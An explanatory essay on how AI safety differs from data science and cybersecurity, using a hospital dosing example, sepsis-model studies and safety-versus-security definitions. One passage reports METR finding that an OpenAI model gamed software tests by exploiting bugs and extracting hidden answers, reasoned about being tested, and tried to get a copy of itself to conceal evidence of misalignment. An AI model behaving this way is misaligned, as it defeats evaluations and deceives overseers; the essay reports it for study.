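# How AI safety differs from data science and cybersecurity, and where the boundaries are disputed

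## What do data science, cybersecurity and AI safety each set out to do?

Data science uses statistics and computing to draw conclusions and make predictions from data. Cybersecurity protects computer systems, networks and data against deliberate attack. AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. The three fields meet because most current AI comes from machine learning, which builds programs, called models, that take their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A data scientist may build a model, a security engineer may guard it and a safety researcher may test it for dangerous behaviour. In a small company, one person may do all of this.

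Data science grew out of statistics. The American statistician John Tukey argued in 1962 that analysing data was a science rather than a branch of mathematics, and in 2001 William Cleveland of Bell Labs proposed "data science" as the name for a form of statistics with more emphasis on computing. Its practitioners judge their work by whether the inference is sound and the prediction accurate, regardless of how the results are later used. An inference is sound when a conclusion from a sample, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, also holds for people outside the sample, and when the stated margin of error is correct. Accuracy is easier to check. The analyst trains the model on part of the data, then counts how often it predicts the rest correctly.

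Cybersecurity began when people started to share computers. On the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, one user could read or overwrite another's files unless something prevented it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT sorted the possible violations into unauthorised reading, unauthorised changing and unauthorised denial of use. Security engineers still work to prevent all three. They call the corresponding goals confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can change it) and availability (authorised people can get at it when they need it). No system achieves these goals against everybody, since a defence that stops a student may not stop an intelligence agency. A security engineer therefore writes down a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might attack, with what means and to what end, and claims only that the system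 is secure against the attacks it describes.

AI safety is the youngest of the three as an organised field, but the worry behind it is old. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that giving learning machines independence also gave them room to defy human wishes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "AI safety engineering" in 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out an influential list of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when the UK held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and both the UK and the US set up AI safety institutes.

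Success in AI safety is the absence of harm, which is hard to measure. A forecast in data science can be checked against the outcome, but a year without harm may mean that the system is safe, or only that nothing has tested it yet.

### One dosing program, inspected three times

Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends the dose and time of a patient's daily injection of a blood thinner. Too little leaves the patient at risk of clots, and too much causes bleeding. The program bases its recommendation on the patient's age, weight, kidney function and latest blood test, and a doctor approves or changes it. The developers fitted the program to ten years of the hospital's records. They gave it the single target of finding the dose and time that most often bring the patient's clotting test into the normal range at eight the next morning. That target is the program's specification, the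 statement (in words, code or a score) of what a system should do.

A data scientist would start by checking whether the records cover the kinds of patient the program will now be used for, and whether any patient appears in both the training data and the testing data, which would make the results look better than they should. They would check whether tests that the program gives a 90 per cent chance of being normal come out normal nine times in ten. They would also ask how wide the margin of error is for rare groups, such as patients on dialysis, and whether the records show what the drug did or only what the doctors chose to do.

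AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their model files against deliberate attack. A security engineer at the hospital would ask who can read the patient records, who can copy the model file, and whether an outsider could alter a blood test on its way to the program or slip false records into the next round of training. The engineer would also ask how the ward would get its doses that evening if criminals locked up the hospital's servers, who would want to carry out any of these attacks, and whether such a person would already have a staff password.

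The safety researcher's questions can follow the five problems that Amodei and colleagues explained with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Each problem has a counterpart on the ward.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | The dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that way is quicker. | Does it reach the clotting target with doses that clash with the patient's other drugs? |
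| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision and so finds no mess. | Can it produce a normal test at eight o'clock without keeping the patient safe at other hours? |
| Scalable oversight | It can only rarely ask people whether a stray object is theirs. | If a specialist has time to review one recommendation in fifty, who catches the errors in the rest? |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. | If it goes on learning on the ward, will it try doses that no doctor would risk? |
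| Distribution shift | It carries its office habits onto a factory floor. | Does it give any sign of trouble when the patient is a child and the records held only adults? |

Distribution shift, in the last row, is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use.

Each of the three might find a different fault in the program. The data scientist discovers that doctors had been giving small doses to patients with weak livers, whose blood already clots slowly. Small doses therefore go together with good test results in the records, and because the program has no data on livers, it recommends too little for some patients with healthy ones. The security engineer finds that the program accepts blood test results from any machine on the hospital network without checking the sender, so a visitor with a laptop could change a dose. The safety researcher finds that the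 program picks a large injection in the early evening for some patients. The effect has fallen to a normal level by eight in the morning, so the program meets its target, but the patient's blood is dangerously thin around midnight.

All three reports are correct, and fixing any one fault leaves the other two in place. One profession's usual checks may also miss faults that another finds. For example, testing the model on held-back records would not expose the midnight problem, because nobody had taken blood at midnight.

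The three fields' questions overlap. Data scientists and safety researchers both want to know what happens with unfamiliar patients, but data scientists measure the size of the error, while safety researchers are concerned with injury to the patient. The flaws that security engineers look for can also kill someone. Whether a death from a forged blood test counts as an AI safety problem depends on the definition of AI safety.

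### The narrow and broad senses of "AI safety"

In its narrow sense, AI safety covers only unintended harm. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real systems. This definition excludes the forged blood test, which was made deliberately. They strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but did not discuss it. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm, as in side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which makes oversight difficult. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, because of poor data, a model too simple for the task or dangerous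 experiments during learning.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introductory brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also defines the field in technical terms. Its definition covers robustness (the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (human operators can analyse and understand it) and specification (its behaviour matches the designer's intentions). CSET argues that the field is needed because engineers can use control theory to help confirm that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, but have no comparable guarantee for machine learning. The definition leaves out training operators and fitting AI into existing networks. That is a large omission on a hospital ward, where a tired doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it is as much a part of the danger as the model is.

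The broad sense also covers deliberate misuse. The fullest official example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include failures of reliability (how consistently a system meets its specification) and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, which can occur even when a system works exactly as intended for an honest user.

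The "broad" sense still leaves out some harms and systems. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They also deal only with general-purpose systems, which would exclude the ordinary dosing program, fitted to one hospital's records for a single task. Amodei and colleagues' scope would include that program. The "broad" sense therefore covers more causes of harm but, in this instance, fewer kinds of system.

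Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, defines the field even more broadly in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). He sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, races between developers or states, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. He argues that the subject extends beyond machine learning, and he borrows from economics, complex systems research, and safety engineering, an older profession that reduces hazards in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants.

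Some researchers use "AI safety" much more narrowly, to mean work to stop AI from causing human extinction. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by grouping it with everyday matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example.

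In Krueger's account, it partly worked and then worked too well. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People who cared about extinction had popularised the longer label because the shorter one had become diluted. Krueger finds that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for work on extinction risk again, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

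The meaning of "alignment" has been just as unsettled. In its plain sense, it means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In the companion essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger traces the word to the technical problem of building a system that people could trust not to act against them. He also recalls a researcher who assured him that they did "just" alignment and none of that crazy safety stuff, and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

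Krueger was present for the shifts in usage he describes, and his evidence for them is a few conversations and a line from his 2021 doctoral thesis. His claim about motive is weaker. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for staying close to everyday machine learning. They wrote that talk of superintelligent machines can become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that one need not invoke extreme cases to study accidents productively. Both reasons may have played a part. Krueger also has cause to want a name that keeps attention on extinction, since he founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence.

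### How to judge a dispute over fields

Sociologists call arguing over such names "boundary work". Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science, instead of looking for an essential difference between them. He used the term to describe how people select certain characteristics of science to build a social boundary around it, often with money, authority or independence at stake.

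His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured to the public in London and wanted more support for research. But the churches held power over education, and practical engineers got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. When Tyndall argued against religion, he described science as useful and tied to observable fact. When he argued against engineering, he described it as theoretical, not pursued for profit, and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. The two descriptions conflict, but each suited the rival he was facing.

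Gieryn identifies three situations in which people are likely to argue this way. They may want to expand into territory that another profession claims, as Tyndall did, or to keep authority and resources for themselves by calling a rival an impostor. They may also want to protect their independence by placing blame elsewhere. His example of the third is a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which argued that basic university research had contributed very little to the leak of military technology to the Soviet Union and so needed no new controls.

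None of this shows that anyone acted in bad faith. Gieryn insists that Tyndall was not lying, because science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose which truth to stress. Similarly, in the hospital case, a statistician who calls the dosing program's faults "really" a data problem may gain a budget by saying so and may also be right, so pointing out the budget does not answer the argument. Gieryn's detailed cases concern the edges of science, not quarrels between technical fields. He thought this style of argument was "no doubt useful" in those quarrels too, but he did not demonstrate it at length.

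A check is therefore needed that does not turn on anyone's motives, and the usual one is a list of the marks of a discipline. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, gives six:

- an object of research, which another discipline may share
- a body of specialist knowledge about that object
- theories and concepts that organise the knowledge
- a technical vocabulary
- research methods that suit the object
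- an institutional form, with taught subjects, university departments and professional associations

Krishnan considers the institutional form perhaps the most crucial, because a field cannot train successors without it. He notes that a new discipline usually begins when a university creates a professorial chair for it. He does not list journals, though many people would. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, likewise distinguishes a discipline from a field or topic by its departments, conferences and labour markets.

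A field doesn't need every mark on the list to count as a discipline, but the more it has, the more likely it is to count as one. Krishnan observes that universities treat English literature as a discipline even though it has no unifying method or stable object of study. He also allows disciplines to share objects of study, so the fact that three professions examine the same dosing program is no evidence against their being separate disciplines. The argument has to be about whether their knowledge, theories and methods differ.

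The institutional mark should be used with caution, because boundary work helps decide which fields get it. In Gieryn's example of a rival branded an impostor, anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh fought the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The university refused its chair of logic to George Combe, the leading phrenologist, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. The anatomists had good scientific reasons, but they also had positions to defend. The number of chairs and departments a field has therefore partly reflects who won such disputes, and a young field will have few of them however good its methods are.

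## Why can an accurate model still be unsafe?

Data scientists have a standard test for whether a model is good. If AI safety needs its own methods, we should be able to see why in cases where a model passes that test and still hurts people.

The test measures expected loss, written as

E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is the information about a case, such as a patient's age, weight and latest blood test. The model is f, so f(x) is its prediction for that case, and y is the actual outcome. The loss function ℓ sets a penalty for each combination of prediction and outcome. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, here the average penalty over all the cases that might come from the same source as the training data. This average depends heavily on common kinds of case and hardly at all on rare ones.

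Developers cannot see every possible case, so they look for a model with a low average loss on the training data, then measure its average loss on cases they held back at random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares a good result to a contract. The result supports a promise about the model's average performance on future cases from the same source, but not about its performance on any particular case or on cases from a different source.

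### A less accurate model that does less harm

Suppose the hospital with the dosing program tests two versions of it on 100,000 past cases. A minor error means the patient needs another blood test, and a grave error means a serious bleed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 950 | 1,998 |
| Grave errors | 50 | 2 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Total cost, if a grave error costs 1,000 times a minor one | 50,950 | 3,998 |

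Model A is more accurate, with half as many errors as model B. But A's 50 grave errors produce a loss of 50,000 and its 950 minor ones a loss of 950, while B's 2 grave errors produce a loss of 2,000 and its 1,998 minor ones a loss of 1,998. The expected loss per case is about 0.51 for A and 0.04 for B. The loss of 1,000 per grave error is an invented figure, but the result does not depend much on it, since B has the lower expected loss whenever a grave error is more than about 22 times as bad as a minor one.

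A data scientist would reply that this example only shows a badly chosen loss function. The formula allows different losses for different errors, so if the developers set ℓ to 1,000 for a missed serious bleed, the same procedure will prefer B. This is called cost-sensitive training. The hospital could also keep its model and change the risk level at which staff act. If p is the probability of a bleed, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000p, and checking has an expected loss of 1 − p, because an unnecessary check has a loss of 1. Staff should therefore check every patient whose risk is above 1 in 1,001. This works only if the model's probabilities are right.

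The reply is correct about the example. Once somebody has put a price on each kind of error, data science has the tools to take account of it. Setting the price is harder, because no hospital record shows how many needless blood tests are worth one death. And even with the right prices, a low expected loss is only good news if y measures what people care about, the dangerous cases are in the data, future patients resemble past ones, and acting on the predictions does not distort the records. (An attacker, who can pick the case where the model does worst, makes an average less useful still.)

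### When the target is wrong

The outcome y is whatever the developers chose to record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs. Cost is a convenient stand-in for need because sicker people generally get more treatment and insurers keep good records of what it costs.

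The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the actual costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same amount, for instance $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

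Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm trained on costs underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

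Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the difference in costs was real and a more accurate model would have reproduced it. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the target to one that combined health with cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. These figures describe the product as it was in 2019. The repair was ordinary data science, but finding the fault required medical records, which the industry's usual test of accuracy on costs did not use.

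A poor target can also make a weak model look strong. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The study measured the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reported that the study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. That works out at roughly 1,700 missed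 cases and 6,100 false alarms.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected to Epic's use of billing codes to decide who had sepsis, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. But he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Each side could be right about how well the model predicted sepsis as that side defined it.

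When a system takes actions, a faulty target can also lead to reward hacking, as with the cleaning robot that switched off its vision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found reward hacking in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. But the model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task disallowed, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

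METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, as it normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

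The most useful figure depends on what the reader wants to know. A company buying software should count an exploit as a failure, because it did not get the program it asked for. Someone worried about what the model could do on a badly guarded network would want to know how often the exploits worked, which the 11.3-hour figure leaves out.

### When the dangerous cases are not in the data

Even with the right target, a test cannot reveal errors on cases it does not contain. Suppose the dosing program makes a fatal error once in a million recommendations. A test on 100,000 cases then has about a 90 per cent chance of including no fatal error. If the developers see none, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that limit, a hospital chain that made ten million recommendations a year would have about 300 deaths a year.

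Cost-sensitive training does not help when the training data has no examples of a rare case, because even a penalty of 1,000 then has no effect. A data scientist can search for rare cases or simulate them, but needs some idea of what to look for, such as a dose that peaks at midnight.

Cases can also be missing from a model's accuracy figures because of how the model is used. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Epic had advised against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count was not back yet, because those scores varied too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made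 up 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The accuracy figures do not cover them, and the model gave no reliable warning of their sepsis.

The number of undiagnosed cases is harder to know. The researchers identified sepsis partly by whether a doctor had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would count as not having it. If the model had also given that patient a low score, the score would count as a correct prediction. Wong and his colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated sepsis. To find cases that doctors had missed, they would have had to read the notes of patients who had never been treated for it.

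### When a model moves to a new place

A model can also fail because its patients differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of Epic's first sepsis model, with 922,754 cases, and found a poor average AUC of 0.65. But the model's results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a weak guide to its performance at any one of them.

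In the 2026 study, the second version beat the first at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Each system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, but the same score still meant different things at different systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert level of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's alert level.

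D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal test scores can perform very differently from each other once the data change. They call the cause underspecification, meaning that many models fit the training data and the target equally well, and chance determines which one the developers get.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. The early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so fitting the early data more accurately would not show which is right. Yet in the standard epidemic model the paper uses, the first version leads to a peak with about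 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5 per cent.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of one program on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. All the copies scored close to 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The small differences on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated pictures. They also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The accuracy of these versions varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

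These programs date from 2020 and are small by current standards, so the figures should not be applied to today's systems. But the basic difficulty does not depend on size. If two models have the same expected loss, expected loss cannot be used to choose between them.

### When predictions lead to decisions

Medical data can contain traces of what doctors already suspected. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The program could score well on old photographs by detecting the ink, but it would be much less useful to a doctor who had not yet formed an opinion about the lesion.

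Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness. One of its inputs was whether the patient was getting antibiotics, which usually means a doctor already suspects an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The second version has largely overcome this. When Wong and his colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

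Once a model is in use, its alerts can affect the data used to measure its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Since these are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert could help create the label that later counts it as correct. Wong and his colleagues warn that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They think the effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old one.

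The distortion can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. If a model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to become seriously ill, and early treatment prevents illness in 60 of them, the records will show 100 alerts but only 40 illnesses. The model will look wrong more often than right. If the developers retrain it on those records, it may learn that patients like those 60 are safe and stop flagging them.

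Underlying this is a difference between predicting and deciding. A prediction estimates what will happen to a patient. A decision needs an estimate of how much difference an action would make, which statisticians write as

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

where Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and x is again what is known about the patient. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, so no test on held-back records can check this estimate directly for each patient.

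Suppose one patient has an 80 per cent chance of going into hospital whether or not a nurse visits, and another has a 30 per cent chance that a visit could cut to 10 per cent. A perfect risk score ranks the first patient higher, but the visit would do more good for the second. Obermeyer and colleagues make this point about the care programmes they studied. Finding the patients who would benefit most is a question about cause and effect, but health systems treated it as one of prediction by assuming that the neediest patients would benefit most.

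Decisions also affect one another. The rule of checking everyone with a risk above 1 in 1,001 counts each false alarm as a harm of 1, regardless of how many came before it. But the thirtieth false alarm of a shift may do far more harm than the first, because by then the nurse has stopped responding. At the alert levels in the 2026 study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Such numbers are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model with an AUC of 0.86 that still produced about six false alerts for every true one, because only 3.3 per cent of the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

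### What data scientists already check

The medical and image-recognition studies above used the methods of statistics and machine learning, so it would be unfair to say that data scientists overlook these problems. Testing the model at hospitals not involved in building it (external validation) exposed the weakness of Epic's first version. An audit that compared scores with health exposed the bias in the care algorithm. Wong and his colleagues also audited the second sepsis model for fairness. After allowing for how common sepsis was in each group, they found no sign that it worked much better or worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

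D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for models that tie on the standard test, and describe three kinds. The hospital could compare the dosing program's errors across groups, such as patients with and without kidney disease. It could test the program on records from another hospital, or change one detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's ward number, and see whether the dose changes. The study's results suggest that developers can often pick a model that does better on such tests without losing accuracy on the standard one.

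Hospitals can monitor a model after installing it, but Wong and his colleagues say there is no standard solution when a model changes the behaviour of the staff it is tested on. The cleanest approach would be to run the old and new models without showing doctors the alerts, so that neither model could influence their decisions. The four health systems could not do this because they relied on the alerts to care for patients. The study was also not designed to show whether the new model saved lives.

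Hospitals have been slow to apply known checks, which is a problem of management more than of science. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's first model by the time of the 2021 study, which its researchers described as the first independent validation. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

The US National Science Foundation wrote in a call for research on safe learning systems that safety takes more than improving accuracy, efficiency and scalability. Besides prediction errors and crashes, it wanted researchers to work on unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and on systems that competently achieve unintended objectives. Data scientists can measure a model's confidence with existing methods, but an unintended objective is harder to measure because the tester has to think of it before choosing an outcome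 to measure that would reveal it.

The usual methods work least well on a system that can recognise a test. A sepsis model applies the same calculation to a patient's data whether or not a researcher is studying it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation in METR's tests and reasoned about the test environment, so its behaviour there may be a poor sample of its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

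METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In ordinary validation, by contrast, fewer observed errors count in a model's favour. METR thinks that finding out whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour better would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not get in a normal pre-release evaluation.

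## How does guarding against accidents differ from guarding against attackers?

A model's expected loss measures how well it does when nobody is trying to make it fail. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted two imaginary computers to show the difference an opponent makes. On "Murphy's computer", faults and mistakes occur at random, and a reliable program has to keep working despite them. On "Satan's computer", a phrase from the security researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to make the program fail in the worst way at the worst time.

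### A checksum and a keyed code

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a message over a line that sometimes garbles it. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule, so that Bob can tell if the message was garbled. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and checks whether the result matches the checksum.

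In the hospital, the laboratory might send the dosing program a blood test result of 247, followed by the sum of its digits, 13. If noise on the line turns the 4 into a 9, the digits add up to 18 and the program rejects the result. But a visitor with a laptop who changes the result to 947 can also change the sum to 20, and the program will accept the forgery. Real checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check in Lin and colleagues' example, catch many more errors than a sum of digits, but an attacker can recalculate them just as easily.

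The laboratory can guard against the visitor with a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k as well as the message m. Only the laboratory and the program have the key, so the visitor can change the result but cannot compute the matching code.

The keyed code also catches random noise, so here the security tool does part of the safety job. It doesn't help if the laboratory measured the blood wrongly, because the laboratory would attach a valid code to the wrong number. It also can't repair a garbled result, as some codes designed for noisy lines can, and that may matter when a ward is waiting for a dose.

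### Who meant the harm, and which way does it run?

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore requires something worth attacking, someone who wants to attack it and a weakness that person can exploit.

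In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Lin (2025) gave the example of an AI system that produces dangerous medical advice. If the cause is biased training data or an invented fact, Lin counts it as a safety problem and recommends better training. If somebody got the same advice by using a jailbreak (an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse), he counts it as a security problem and recommends checking and filtering the inputs.

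Outside AI, too, academic definitions often use intent to distinguish security from safety, as Jore (2019) notes in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*. Intent is less useful before anyone knows the cause. When a patient's dose looks wrong, hospital staff have to act quickly, and a fixed maximum dose protects the patient whether the wrong number came from a faulty sensor or a criminal.

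Intent also comes in degrees. Lin's slides show a spectrum from hardware failure through poor maintenance to targeted attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and gives the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot as an example.

Qi and colleagues treat intent as one of four differences between safety and security, along with what each field protects, how it frames its problems mathematically, and how governments and courts deal with it. In their account, safety work tries to stop the system from harming the world, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, while security work tries to stop malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system, for instance by adding false records to its training data.

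By this test, the dosing program's large evening injection is a safety failure because the program harms the patient. A thief copying the model file is a security failure, even if every patient still gets the right dose.

A forged blood test involves harm in both directions, because the visitor corrupts the program's data and the program then injures the patient. Qi and colleagues count the corruption as a security failure and the injury as a safety matter, which is why they call security a precondition for safety in many cases. Their test is easier to use for separating the stages of an event than for assigning the whole event to one field. It also doesn't always agree with the test of intent, most visibly over jailbreaks.

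Neither test is new. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions of "safety" and "security" in the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Their framework similarly sorts the definitions by whether the cause is malicious or accidental and by what suffers the damage.

### When an opponent picks the input

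Safety and security problems can also differ in mathematical form. Qi and colleagues observe that engineers can often treat accidents as a matter of lowering the expected loss on inputs as they naturally arrive. Against an attacker, engineers face a min-max problem, in which they try to minimise a loss that somebody else is trying to maximise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted image-recognition programs that nobody could fool by making tiny changes to a picture. They wrote the problem as

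min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is an ordinary input, y is the correct answer, δ is the change an attacker makes to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. L is the loss, and θ stands for the model's internal settings. The inner part (max) represents the attack, which finds the permitted change that produces the highest loss. E averages that loss over the ordinary inputs. The outer part (min) represents training, which adjusts the settings to make this average as low as possible.

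The best model for guarding against accidents can differ from the best model for guarding against attackers. In the invented example below, a laboratory reading may be correct, one unit too low or one unit too high. When errors are random, 98 per cent of readings are correct, 1 per cent are too low and 1 per cent are too high.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the reading is correct | 1 | 3 |
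| Loss if it is one unit too low | 1 | 4 |
| Loss if it is one unit too high | 40 | 5 |
| Average loss with random errors | 1.39 | 3.03 |
| Loss if an attacker picks the error | 40 | 5 |

Model C is better if errors arise only by chance, and model D is better if an attacker can alter the readings, even though the possible errors are the same in both cases. D protects better against attacks but does worse on correct readings. Qi and colleagues report the same trade-off in real systems, where training a model against attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which may make it less safe to use.

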